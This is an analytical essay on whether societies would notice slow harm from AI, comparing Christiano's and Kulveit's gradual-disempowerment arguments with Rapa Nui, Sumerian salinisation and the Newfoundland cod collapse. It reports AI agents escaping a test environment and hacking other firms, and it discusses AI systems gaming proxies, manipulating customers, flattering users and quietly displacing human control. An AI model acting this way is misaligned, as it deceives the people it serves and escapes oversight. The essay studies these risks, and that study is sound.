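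It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in a national household survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources have similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. A revision to the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference.

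@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology news site, reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. This fits Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of no widespread job loss, but it does not rule out an employment gap among young workers. A finance director who hires six trainees instead of eight may not attribute the reduction to AI, and AI may not be the cause.

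On this evidence, the fall in entry-level hiring is probably real, at least in the kinds of office work where both data sources show it. AI is a plausible cause, partly because the decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But we don't know how much of the decline it caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The case supports the view that modern societies would notice slow harm, but it gives less reason to expect them to agree on a response. A year after the first report, economists still disagree about the cause, which will make it hard to agree on how bad the change is or what to do about it.

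### The letters of July 2026

Some people are trying to reach agreement before the evidence is complete. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

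The letter shows that people building AI are concerned about it too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a society changing without reflection. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would notice a slow change. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The signatories were also looking ahead to AI systems that could automate AI research. A sudden break-in and a forecast of rapid progress are both easier to notice than the gradual changes that creeping normality hides.

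They do fit what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", in which people expect a breakthrough in AI and act on that expectation enough to change how AI develops. People who act on a forecast can respond before a harm appears in the records. But someone has to make a forecast that others believe, which is easier for a dramatic event than for a loss of a point or two a year.

More than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives published "We Must Act Now" on 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, so their appeal cannot have been a reaction to it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted sixteen Nobel laureates among them. They too were worried mainly about speed. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), they warned of an economic transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster.

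Politicians had begun to respond by then. On 14 July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that House Democrats were holding a session on AI policy and that calls for a moratorium on new data centres were becoming mainstream in the party. Data centres are large buildings that voters can see and object to. A public already uneasy about AI may well look harder at slower changes too, and ask for figures on them.

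## The case that what AI may erode is harder to see than a forest

Voters who ask for figures on slow changes will get figures only on what people can count. For autonomy or the quality of a government, those figures will be proxies, and some writers on AI expect the proxies to look healthy for years while autonomy and government get worse. Their argument would apply even to a society that kept perfect records.

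### How proxies come apart

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He starts by distinguishing goals that can be pursued by trial and error from goals that can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has to understand the question, because no quick result shows whether Bob has reached a good answer. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or increasing your wealth on paper and increasing your control over resources.

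In each pair the measurable goal is already easier to pursue. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen the gap, because AI systems can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best.

As a rough illustration, suppose a police force wants fewer reported burglaries, and each policy it could adopt changes both how many burglaries happen and how many victims report them. Assume these two effects on the reported figure are independent and normally distributed across policies, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the force compares ten policies and keeps the one with the best figure, the figure improves by about 2.2 points on average, half from fewer burglaries and half from less reporting. If an AI system searches 10,000 policies, the figure improves by about 5.4 points, with the same split. The town is safer than it would have been with the smaller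 search, but the figure now exaggerates the improvement by about 2.7 points instead of 1.1.

So a wider gap between the score and the real goal makes people worse off only if the things that raise the score also damage the goal, for instance if officers spend their days talking victims out of filing reports. Christiano expects this to happen eventually. In his scenario, profits at first reflect the value that companies deliver to customers, but later come mostly from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors in ever more profitable companies try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers merely persuade them that they have done so.

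Christiano expects people to fight back for a while by recognising the failures, choosing better proxies and restricting the worst abuses. Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios leave out reactions that slow the harm is therefore weaker against Christiano than against Kulveit and colleagues. But Christiano also expects the repairs to become too hard for human reasoning as the economy becomes more complex. People would then need AI for the repairs too, and would have to give it a measurable target. For example, a regulator might find that banks' AI systems mislead customers and buy another AI system to catch misleading offers. If she judges the new system by how many customers complain afterwards, she is relying on a proxy again.

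Christiano expects many people to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. There may be large populist movements for reform, though he thinks they will mostly be badly aimed. He also expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. He expects intellectual elites to be uncertain whether things are going well, because people will be getting richer and the forces taking control from them will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a moment when people agree that the world has gone badly wrong. A society could get some way through the first three of the four stages of noticing and still fail at the last.

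*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) explains why the optimists would have an advantage in such an argument. They could point to GDP, healthcare statistics and life satisfaction surveys, which would look good because AI systems would be working to improve those numbers. People who disagreed may have only a feeling that the world could be better.

A small precedent comes from American police departments, which track crime with a system called CompStat whose results affect officers' pay and promotion. Citing a podcast, Clarke writes that New York's reported crime rate was down 80% one year, while officers interviewed put the fall at only about 40%. If those numbers are roughly right, about half of the reported fall was real. The discrepancy came out because officers knew what they were doing and some of them talked about it.

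Clarke worries that tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in a comment on Clarke's essay that AI systems are much easier to inspect than people, so an institution that replaces its staff with AI one at a time need not become more opaque. He conceded that a single system running a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. If one system ran the New York police department, for example, there would be no officers to interview.

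### Why institutions serve people at all

Christiano explains how a figure can mislead. Kulveit and colleagues ask the more basic question of why institutions serve people at all. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But governments and companies also need human labour, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content even when nobody makes them. If AI systems did the work, this reason would weaken, although elections could carry on as before.

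Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence, but their own discussion of rentier states suggests that this is a little too strong. Rentier states live on oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their citizens' work, and they tend to answer less to their citizens. They only partly resemble an economy run largely by AI, because they still need human officials and soldiers, but they give people some idea of what to look for. People would also have to look past prosperity. An oil state can be rich, and an AI-run economy could likewise thrive by the traditional measures while it served people less and less.

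Kulveit and colleagues add that people have nothing outside a whole civilisation to compare it with. Countries that hold back from AI could provide a comparison for a while, but they may trade with countries that adopt it and read what those countries' AI systems write.

### A council that takes advice

People who call a good "unmeasurable" may mean that nobody has measured it, that no good measure of it exists, that people disagree about what it is, or that the change is altering the standard they judge it by. These problems need different remedies, and some are much more serious than others.

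The twenty members of a town council might start using an AI adviser to draft the budget, compare planning applications and answer residents' letters. They would still debate and vote, but some residents might begin to wonder whether the town still governs itself. Kulveit and colleagues similarly imagine national politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

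The first difficulty is that nobody recorded how often members rewrote a draft budget before the adviser arrived, so there is nothing to compare with the present. The clerk could start counting tomorrow and could reconstruct some of the earlier years from old minutes. This is the easiest of the four difficulties to fix, but it gets harder every year as former members forget how they reached their decisions.

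Suppose the clerk does count, and finds that members amended 40 items in the adviser's first budget and 6 in its fifth. Members may have stopped reading the drafts, or the adviser may have learned what they want, so they have less to correct. The count is 6 in either case, so it is not a good measure of who is in charge. The clerk could improve on it by asking members to write down their priorities before they see the draft, and then checking how well the draft fits. This would distinguish an inattentive council from a well-served one, but only if members set their priorities without asking the adviser what they should be.

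Even with perfect records, people could disagree about what self-government is. One council member says a town governs itself when residents get the services they want. By that standard the adviser is a great success, because the council now repairs roads in half the time. Another says the people whom residents elected must make the decisions and be able to defend them at a public meeting, which several of her colleagues no longer can. Both are right about the facts. The town can notice both changes by measuring the repairs and the failures to explain separately, but further measurement wouldn't show which change matters more.

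Ten years later, most members have never drafted a budget. They and most residents think a councillor's job is to choose among the three options the adviser offers. When the members watch a recording of an old budget meeting, at which their predecessors argued until midnight about a library, they feel sorry for them.

This is a harder problem than a shifting baseline, which a good record can correct. The present members know exactly what the old meetings were like but no longer value them, and no archive can show that they should. For anyone who relies on records, this is the most serious of the four difficulties.

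People's standards can also change for the better. In January 2025, Matthew Barnett responded to Kulveit and colleagues by asking whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that people don't generally regard this as bad. A duke in 1750 might have called it a catastrophe. But the aristocracy's power went to other people, whereas the council's would go to an AI system, and people disagree about whether an AI system's interests should count.

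Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) defends a milder version. He argues that people are often selfish, close-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people want. In that case, residents who notice no loss may not have lost anything. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit answered that the outcome depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving decisions they don't really make. He compares them to the British monarch. HM Revenue & Customs still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer has much say in what those taxes are.

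### Losses that people feel at once

Another reader replied that English kings knew what they were losing. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. The power to govern is as abstract as autonomy, but it was obvious when a king had lost it. Similarly, a man whose benefit claim a computer has rejected, and who can find nobody to hear his appeal, may not be able to say exactly what he has lost, but he will probably notice that he has lost something.

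Somebody took something from both the king and the claimant against their will. The council, by contrast, gives its power away one agenda item at a time and gets something useful in return, so nobody has a reason to object at any particular meeting.

Clarke gives a historical case closer to the council's. In 1769 the Māori were the only people in New Zealand. They gained from trade with the British, who supplied guns and metal tools. A tribe that refused to trade risked destruction by neighbours who had bought guns. About 540 chiefs signed a treaty they knew would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future.

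The Māori at first became richer while they were losing control, as Christiano expects people to do. But they noticed, and some fought the British in the New Zealand Wars. They were also losing land, which surveyors could map. The case is better evidence that people can notice a loss of control too late, or be unable to stop it, than that they would miss it altogether.

Davidson thinks the harm from AI would often be visible in other people's lives. People who let AI systems exploit their weaknesses would do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people want, so a society that gets most of its culture from AI systems may change its idea of doing well. Davidson's mechanism also requires people to make different choices, so that others can compare the results. It would work better for an addictive app, which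 one neighbour can delete and another keep, than for a council that the whole town shares.

The contrast with the forest is also weaker than it first appears. Diamond's chiefs and gardeners could have learned from a yearly count how many palms were left, but not whether the clearing was worth it. As far as we know, nobody made such a count. And if Diamond is right that the palms had lost their economic importance before the last one fell, the islanders' standard had changed as well. Three of the four difficulties could therefore have arisen on Rapa Nui.

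The exception is the lack of a good measure, which does make an abstract good harder to see than a forest. Counting trees may not settle what a forest is worth, but people can tell that an island without trees has no forest. An abstract good can be lost while everything people are used to counting survives. For example, a council can keep its elections, meetings and minutes long after its members have stopped deciding anything.

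### What could count against the argument

If we treat poor figures as evidence that AI is doing harm, and good figures as evidence that AI is hiding it, no figures could count against the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They say that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligent systems, but no testable ones about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". They run an AI company, so they have a stake in the question, but their point is a good one.

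It partly applies to slow drift. Clarke reads Christiano's account as assuming that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy, so defenders of the account can explain a lack of evidence today by saying it is still too early.

Good figures should still count as some evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that her council has lost control of its decisions. She expects good figures in 95% of years if it has kept control, and in 80% if it has not. After one good year, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. She cannot raise it by arguing that a hidden loss of control would produce good figures, because she thinks they are even more likely without one. A bad year should instead raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. If she expected good figures equally often in both cases, she could learn nothing from them and would need some other test.

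She could propose that the council switch off its adviser for a month and see whether members can produce a budget and defend it in public. If they manage easily, they probably haven't lost much. Christiano's account could also fail a test well before AI runs the economy. It implies that where AI systems work to improve a reported figure, independent audits should find that the gap between the figure and reality keeps growing and gets harder to close each time. Ten years of audits that found neither would be strong evidence against it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose measures of human influence that people could track, which would be pointless if nobody could detect the drift.

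Barnett and colleagues also find the AI risks with direct precedents in existing systems the most plausible. Their examples are sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters its users, and reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In both, doing well on a proxy no longer means achieving the goal it stood for. So the first steps of Christiano's account have the kind of precedent that Barnett and colleagues look for.

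They would probably dispute the later steps. They argue that developers have made language models much more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and fixing those problems in the next version. This is evidence that repair works, but Christiano also expects it to work for a while, so it does not yet favour either side. The two sides disagree about whether people can keep making repairs once AI systems do most of the work, and nobody has seen that happen.

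Davidson gives the best reason to think societies can notice slow harm from AI. People have time to understand a slow problem, and they will have powerful AI to help. A town that suspects its AI adviser could ask a rival system to examine five years of budgets, which human auditors may not have time to do. But this works only if the rival system reports unwelcome facts honestly and enough people want to hear them.

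Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own position, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and companies stop offering systems that tell the truth about it. People who want to see what is happening still can, but the rest deny that it is happening or that it is bad, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. He still thinks changes on that scale are unlikely, partly because radical cultural change often happens as an older generation dies off, and he does not expect older generations to die off in a world with such advanced AI.

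## Did the people of the old collapses fail to notice?

The comparison with AI starts from the claim that people on Rapa Nui and in similar places did not notice environmental damage in time. This claim is easily confused with two others about the loss itself and its effects. Archaeologists accept that the islanders lost their forest, but they argue fiercely about whether this brought their society down and have very little evidence on whether the islanders noticed the loss in time.

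### Fifteen genomes and a map of gardens

"Ecocide" is the usual name for the theory that the islanders ruined themselves by destroying their forest. On this theory, perhaps 15,000 people lived on the island at its height, and famine and war killed most of them in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s put the population at only 1,500 to 3,000. Long before Diamond, the French explorer La Pérouse blamed the bare landscape on "the imprudence of their ancestors" after spending one day there in 1786 (Hunt and Lipo 2013, *The Human Transformation of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Pacific Ocean)*).

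The best evidence against a crash comes from Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who had probably been born before the slave raids of the 1860s. When a population shrinks sharply, the survivors pass on only part of its genetic variety, and the loss is visible in their descendants' genomes for generations. The researchers simulated many histories of the island, with crashes of different sizes in the 1600s, and compared the results with the real genomes. Crashes that left only 10% to 50% of the people alive did not fit. The best match was slow growth until the 1860s, with no crash before then. In that decade, Peruvian slavers kidnapped a third of the islanders and a smallpox outbreak followed, leaving about 110 people.

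The test does not rule out a smaller loss, such as a quarter of the population. Genomes also cannot show what happened to the trees or what anyone thought about it, and Moreno-Mayar and colleagues draw conclusions only about population size.

Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, estimated how many people the island could feed. The islanders grew sweet potatoes and other crops in rock gardens, plots where broken stone keeps the soil moist and adds nutrients. The researchers searched for these gardens using infrared satellite images and a machine-learning model trained on gardens surveyed on the ground. They found only 0.76 square kilometres, compared with between 4.9 and 21.1 in an earlier survey. They calculated that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, and that the island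 as a whole probably supported about 3,000.

These population figures assume 760 hectares of gardens, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. At the same yields, 76 hectares would feed about 390 people at most, far fewer than the Europeans saw. Either the map misses many gardens or most of the food came from elsewhere, and critics had already suspected both. In Science News' *A new study challenges the idea*, the archaeologist Christopher Stevenson objects that the map shows no gardens on the middle slopes of the largest volcano, where he says there are many. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg add that the islanders had other productive ways of farming. The map is therefore much weaker evidence against a crash than the genomes are, and it has no bearing on what people noticed.

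Other researchers have estimated the population from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) reports several declines that lasted for generations and calls them demographic collapses. But *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) attributes the dips in such estimates to sampling error and the calibration of the dates. None of its models supports a collapse before Europeans arrived, but there are too few dates to tell confidently whether the loss of forest or changes in climate affected the population at all.

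A fall from 15,000 people to 3,000 now looks very unlikely, though a milder decline remains possible. This matters for the first premise because people who never starved had less to notice, even though they lost a forest.

### How the forest disappeared

What people on Rapa Nui could have seen depends on how the trees disappeared. In Diamond's account, saplings growing back on old gardens hid the loss. Hunt and Lipo think few saplings had the chance to grow, and Hunt once told The Independent that "the last tree may simply have died". *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (Hunt and Lipo, 2025) models a rat population that reaches 11.2 million within 47 years and eats 95% of the palm seeds, enough to stop the forest from regrowing. Hunt and Lipo also cite evidence from the Hawaiian island of O'ahu, where lowland palms had nearly vanished before charcoal from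 local fires began to settle in the lake mud.

A forest dying this way would have looked healthy for a long time. Suppose palms lived for 500 years, the forest had palms of every age, and no seedling survived once the rats came. One palm in 500 would die each year, so in forty years of adult life an islander would see the forest thin by 8%. She might notice the lack of young palms sooner, but only if she knew that a forest should have them.

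Diamond's defenders have a good reply. In *Respect versus contempt for evidence*, Flenley, Butler and Bahn point out that the palm's closest relative may live for 700 years or more. If rats had only stopped new palms from growing after about 1200, many old ones should still have been standing when Europeans arrived, but none were. Charcoal always accompanies the loss of forest on Rapa Nui, unlike on O'ahu, and archaeologists have found burnt palm stumps. They argue that people, not rats, lit the fires.

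Diamond answered his critics in 2011, saying that nearly all other archaeologists with active programmes on Easter Island consider Hunt and Lipo "transparently wrong" (quoted in RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*). He argued that most other Polynesian islands also had rats but did not lose all their forest, according to SourceWatch's wiki page *Easter Island (parable) arguments*. According to the same page, most palm seeds preserved outside caves have no gnaw marks, whereas Hunt and Lipo say that rats had gnawed most of the nuts.

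The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Flenley and colleagues accept that rats did some of the damage, and Hunt and Lipo's 2025 paper attributes the loss of trees to rats and human clearing together. In both accounts, people cut and burned trees, and they must have known about each tree they felled.

Paul Bahn and John Flenley thought that the islanders also knew about the forest as a whole. In a 1992 book, quoted in Curry's *The Myth(?) of Easter Island's Ecocide* (2011), they wrote that whoever felled the last tree could see that it was the last. Diamond later popularised their theory of the collapse, but in his version nobody notices the last palm fall. Neither version rests on testimony, but if Bahn and Flenley were right that someone knowingly cut down the last tree, the island would be a warning about motives.

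The overall pace fits Diamond's account better. Mieth, Kühlem and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Change and Cultural Continuity*, cite an estimate that 19.7 million palms once grew on the island, and say that the islanders cleared them over about four centuries. That comes to about 49,000 palms a year, or a tenth of the original forest in forty years. But they cleared the forest in phases, at different times in different places. A family might have watched its own hillside turn from forest to gardens within a decade without knowing how much forest was left on the other side of the island.

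### A billion stones

Once the trees were gone, rain and wind began to carry off the garden soil, and the islanders responded. According to Mieth and colleagues, they spread about 1.14 billion stones over their gardens over four centuries, which probably took more labour than all the statues. (Davis and colleagues mapped 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, which would mean 1,500 stones per square metre, so the map is probably missing gardens or the stone count is too high.) The German Archaeological Institute's *Pre-Contact Resource Management on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* describes stone basins, channels and embankments along the island's only seasonal stream. The islanders also cut an outlet into the crater lake above, so they could send water down the stream when it had not rained.

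People who respond to a problem have noticed something, but not necessarily the decline. Divided among 3,000 people, the billion stones come to two or three per person per day. A gardener with no memory of the forest would still have reason to add stones if she saw that her soil was dry and that her neighbour's stones helped. Her daughter would grow up thinking of the stones as part of gardening, and might be puzzled to hear that her great-grandmother planted under trees.

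The same is true of other signs that Flenley and colleagues read as evidence of strain. Around 1640, grass largely replaced wood in the islanders' hearths. People gathered smaller and smaller shellfish, and dolphin bones disappear from the later layers at one beach, perhaps because the islanders no longer had canoes fit for hunting at sea. A cook who burned grass would have known that firewood was short, but what matters for creeping normality is whether she knew that it had once been plentiful.

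So adaptation is weak evidence that people noticed a slow decline. Suppose we start out 50% confident that the islanders understood the long decline. We think there is a 90% chance they would have covered their gardens with stones if they understood it, and a 60% chance if they only saw dry soil. Finding the stones should then raise our confidence to 60%.

Deforestation is weak evidence that the islanders failed to notice. A chief who needed trunks for a statue, or a family that needed a garden by spring, might have understood the trend and cut the trees anyway. The islanders may also have approved of it. Hunt and Lipo argue that burning the palms fed poor soils and that clearing made the island more productive for farmers. Lipo told Binghamton University that the change "wasn't a human disaster". If he is right, the islanders could have passed the first three stages of noticing and stopped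 at the last because the change was not bad for them. Mieth and colleagues, who describe severe soil loss, would probably disagree.

Excavators found 227 fragments of palm nutshell in a stone basin by the stream, along with a cache of seeds that somebody had laid under white clay. Two of the shells date from between about 1460 and 1620, when palms must have been getting scarce. They could mean that people had begun to treasure palms, or that people were making the same kind of offering their ancestors had made when the island was full of palms. We can't tell which from the shells.

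The islanders' own stories are weak evidence that they noticed the forest shrinking. Flenley and colleagues cite legends of war and famine between about 1650 and 1680. But according to *easter island genocide or ecocide* (2005), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, outsiders collected most of the island's myths in the nineteenth century, after the population had collapsed and the traditional keepers of those stories had been killed or deported. Survivors of slave raids and smallpox may have worked some of their own disasters into the stories. Even an accurate memory of famine wouldn't show that people had noticed the slow loss of the forest.

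### Salt in the fields of Sumer

We might learn more from written records. In 1958 the Assyriologist Thorkild Jacobsen and the archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams argued that irrigation had slowly ruined fields in southern Mesopotamia, now part of Iraq. River water contains a little salt, which stays behind when the water evaporates from a badly drained field. Jacobsen and Adams relied largely on clay tablets on which officials had recorded fields and harvests.

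Wheat, which tolerates salt less well than barley, fell from about half the grain crop around 3500 BC to a sixth roughly a thousand years later, and to under 2% around the city of Girsu by 2100 BC. Average yields there fell from 2,537 litres per hectare around 2400 BC to 1,460 by 2100 BC. Temple surveyors noted patches of salty ground in particular fields, including fields that earlier surveyors had listed as free of salt.

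So somebody saw the salt and wrote it down, but the long fall in yields would have been much harder to detect. The decline averaged 3.6 litres a year, which adds up to about 4% of the harvest over a thirty-year career. If harvests varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 20%, the formula used earlier for a yearly survey implies that a straight-line trend would take about a hundred years to reach two standard errors. An archive can cover a hundred years, but an official would have had to compare tablets written generations apart, as Jacobsen and Adams did about four thousand years later.

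Powell (1985), in *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture*, rejected the theory. He argued that the tablets did not establish a progressive decline and that farmers could control the salt by washing it out of the soil and leaving fields fallow. Artzy and Hillel (1988), in *A defense of the theory of progressive soil salinization*, replied that the process was practically uncontrollable under ancient conditions.

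Neither account is a clear example of unnoticed decline. If Powell is right, farmers saw the salt and coped, and if Artzy and Hillel are right, they may have seen it but been unable to stop it. The case would support the first premise only if the damage was real and the people of southern Mesopotamia failed to recognise it as a lasting trend. The surveyors' notes on salty fields are some evidence that they did recognise it.

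Tes' *Salty Sumerians*, a short piece in a British education magazine, infers that the Sumerians knew about the salt because they switched from wheat to barley. Like the argument from the garden stones, this infers what people knew from what they did. A farmer might sow barley because it had done better last year, or because the temple wanted barley for rations. Farmers also don't need writing to respond to salt. Science Societies' *Saline soils and the agricultural failure of a prehistoric population* describes how the Hohokam, who irrigated desert land in what is now Arizona, left salt-damaged fields fallow and dug ditches to new ones farther from the river.

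### The shoguns who counted trees

Tokugawa Japan looks like the best case for records. *The Green Archipelago* (1989), by the historian Conrad Totman, describes how builders of castles and cities stripped much of the country's accessible old forest in the seventeenth century. In 1666 the shogun's government warned that bare hills were causing erosion and floods, and told people to plant seedlings. Over the next two centuries, officials and villages restricted felling, surveyed woodland and eventually planted trees on a large scale. Diamond's *Collapse*, which draws on Totman, mentions a 1773 inventory that counted 4,114 trees in a single forest and classed 573 of them as crooked or knotty.

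The shogun's officials made their inventory of trees more than a century after the warning. They did not need it to learn that rivers were silting up and that good timber was hard to find. They may have counted trees because they had already noticed the problem, and used the counts to manage it. A similar inventory from Rapa Nui would still tell us much more about what the islanders noticed.

The recovery was also patchy. The Japanese historian Mizumoto Kunihiko has pointed to hills that villagers kept under grass and scrub for much of the period so that they could cut the growth to fertilise their fields. These villagers might have noticed the loss of their trees but preferred to have the fertiliser.

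Besides its records, Japan had rapid deforestation that was hard to miss, rulers who could close a forest by decree, and a wet climate in which trees grow back quickly. Rapa Nui had none of these, as far as we know. Even if we treat each of these four factors as simply present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and we have looked at only four societies, which is too few to tell how much difference writing made. It may well have helped, since a list of trees can outlast the person who counted them, but a strong government in a rainy country might have saved its forests without written records.

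### What could settle it

The islanders may have left written testimony. They carved a script, rongorongo, on wooden tablets, of which a couple of dozen survive. Nobody has managed to read it, and scholars disagree about whether it is older than the first European visits. A deciphered record of canoes becoming scarce, or of groves that stood under a former chief, would be better evidence of whether the islanders noticed the loss of their trees than another estimate of the population.

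Archaeologists could look for signs that people noticed a shortage coming and acted before it reached them. Suppose they found walls that islanders had built around palm seedlings in about 1400, when most of the forest was still standing. Foresight could explain those walls, but dry soil or a lack of firewood could not. Finding no walls would prove less, since people might have foreseen the loss and not cared. In Mesopotamia, the equivalent would be a letter in which an official compared his own harvests with those of his grandfather's time.

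The islanders' level of contact with other societies also matters, because a visitor can notice what residents have got used to. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found that the ancient islanders had about 10% Native American ancestry, and dated the contact to roughly 1250–1430. Antiquity's *Rapa Nui not as isolated as expected* (2025) reports on a study of ritual sites across Polynesia that questions whether the island developed alone after its first settlement. If canoes were still arriving while the forest shrank, the islanders may have had something to compare their island with.

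For now, the first premise is unproven, and anyone who cites Rapa Nui as a society that failed to notice its decline is citing Diamond's conjecture. This weakens the argument about AI less than it might seem to. Studies of fishers and birdwatchers still support the second premise, that people generally tend to forget, although they showed this in individuals and not in a whole society. Those who expect modern societies to notice slow harm also can't cite the islanders as an example of people who saw everything and adapted.

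The remains do show people dealing competently with one shortage after another while the forest kept shrinking, and something similar could happen with AI. A hospital might let an AI system read its scans and find, some years later, that its younger doctors can't tell when the system is wrong. It might then buy a second system to check the first and, when the two give different results too often, train a few specialists to decide which is right. Each step is a sensible response to a problem everyone in the hospital can see, but none requires anyone to ask how many of the doctors used to be able to read scans themselves.

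## Does measuring a decline lead a society to notice it?

Nobody can read any written records the people of Rapa Nui may have left, so we cannot tell whether good figures would have helped them. Three modern declines are a better test, because scientists or officials took measurements during each one. Canadian government scientists assessed the cod off Newfoundland almost every year before the fishery closed in 1992. British scientists had measured the ozone above Antarctica for nearly thirty years when they reported in 1985 that much of it was vanishing each spring. American death certificates recorded a rise in deaths among middle-aged white people from 1999 on, but two economists did not point it out until 2015.

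### The cod that trawlers could still find

People have fished for northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland since about 1481. In the 1960s foreign trawlers began catching huge numbers of them on the offshore banks where they gather to spawn. The catch peaked at 800,000 tons in 1968, and the stock fell from about 3 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about half a million by the late 1970s. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast. Its Department of Fisheries and Oceans planned to limit the catch to about a fifth of the fishable cod each year, and by the mid-1980s the stock had grown to just over a million tonnes.

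Nobody can count cod directly, so the department's scientists relied on two proxies. A research vessel made sample hauls each autumn, and commercial trawlers reported how much they caught for a given amount of fishing. The trawlers' catch rates would be a cheap and accurate guide to the stock if they always halved when the number of fish halved. According to *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997), the scientists calibrated their estimates with catch rates alone in 1983 and did not stop using catch rates until May 1992.

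A trawler's crew looks for the densest patches of fish. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of research hauls that caught less than 100 kg of cod grew from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992. The share that caught between 100 and 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%, while the share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5%. If hauls in these three groups averaged 20, 250 and 1,000 kg, the overall average would have dropped by more than half, from about 85 kg to 39 kg, but a crew that could find the dense patches would still have averaged 1,000 kg per haul.

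Researchers dispute how badly this misled the scientists. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that reliance on catch rates was one of two main causes of the overfishing. They thought the rates followed roughly the square root of the stock, so that if three-quarters of the fish disappeared, the catch rate would fall only by half. Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the department, reply that the rates tracked the stock reasonably well until about 1984, and that the worst overestimate, in 1987, came from an abnormally high reading by the research vessel the year before. Although they had their department's reputation to defend, they concede that catch rates rose between 1988 and 1990 while the stock was shrinking. If they are right about 1987, the research vessel's readings, a second and independent proxy, also misled the scientists.

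Some people doubted the figures at the time. In a 1986 working paper, G. H. Winters argued that the department had been overestimating the stock since the late 1970s. He was probably right that boats were taking too many fish. He also thought the stock had shrunk between 1983 and 1985, though later estimates show it growing until 1985. His colleagues therefore had a decent reason to doubt part of his argument, and could easily have doubted the rest too.

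Inshore fishermen doubted the figures too. They worked near the coast with fixed traps and nets, and had to wait for the cod to come to them. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* (Hutchings and Ferguson, 2000) found that the catch rates they reported fell by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets between 1980 and 1991. The real decline may have been steeper, because over the same years they had switched to larger traps and finer nets and left them in the water for longer. But the officials had another explanation for the poor inshore seasons of the mid-1980s. Few young cod had survived from 1976 and 1977, and Murphy and Shelton note that inshore catches did recover after 1985.

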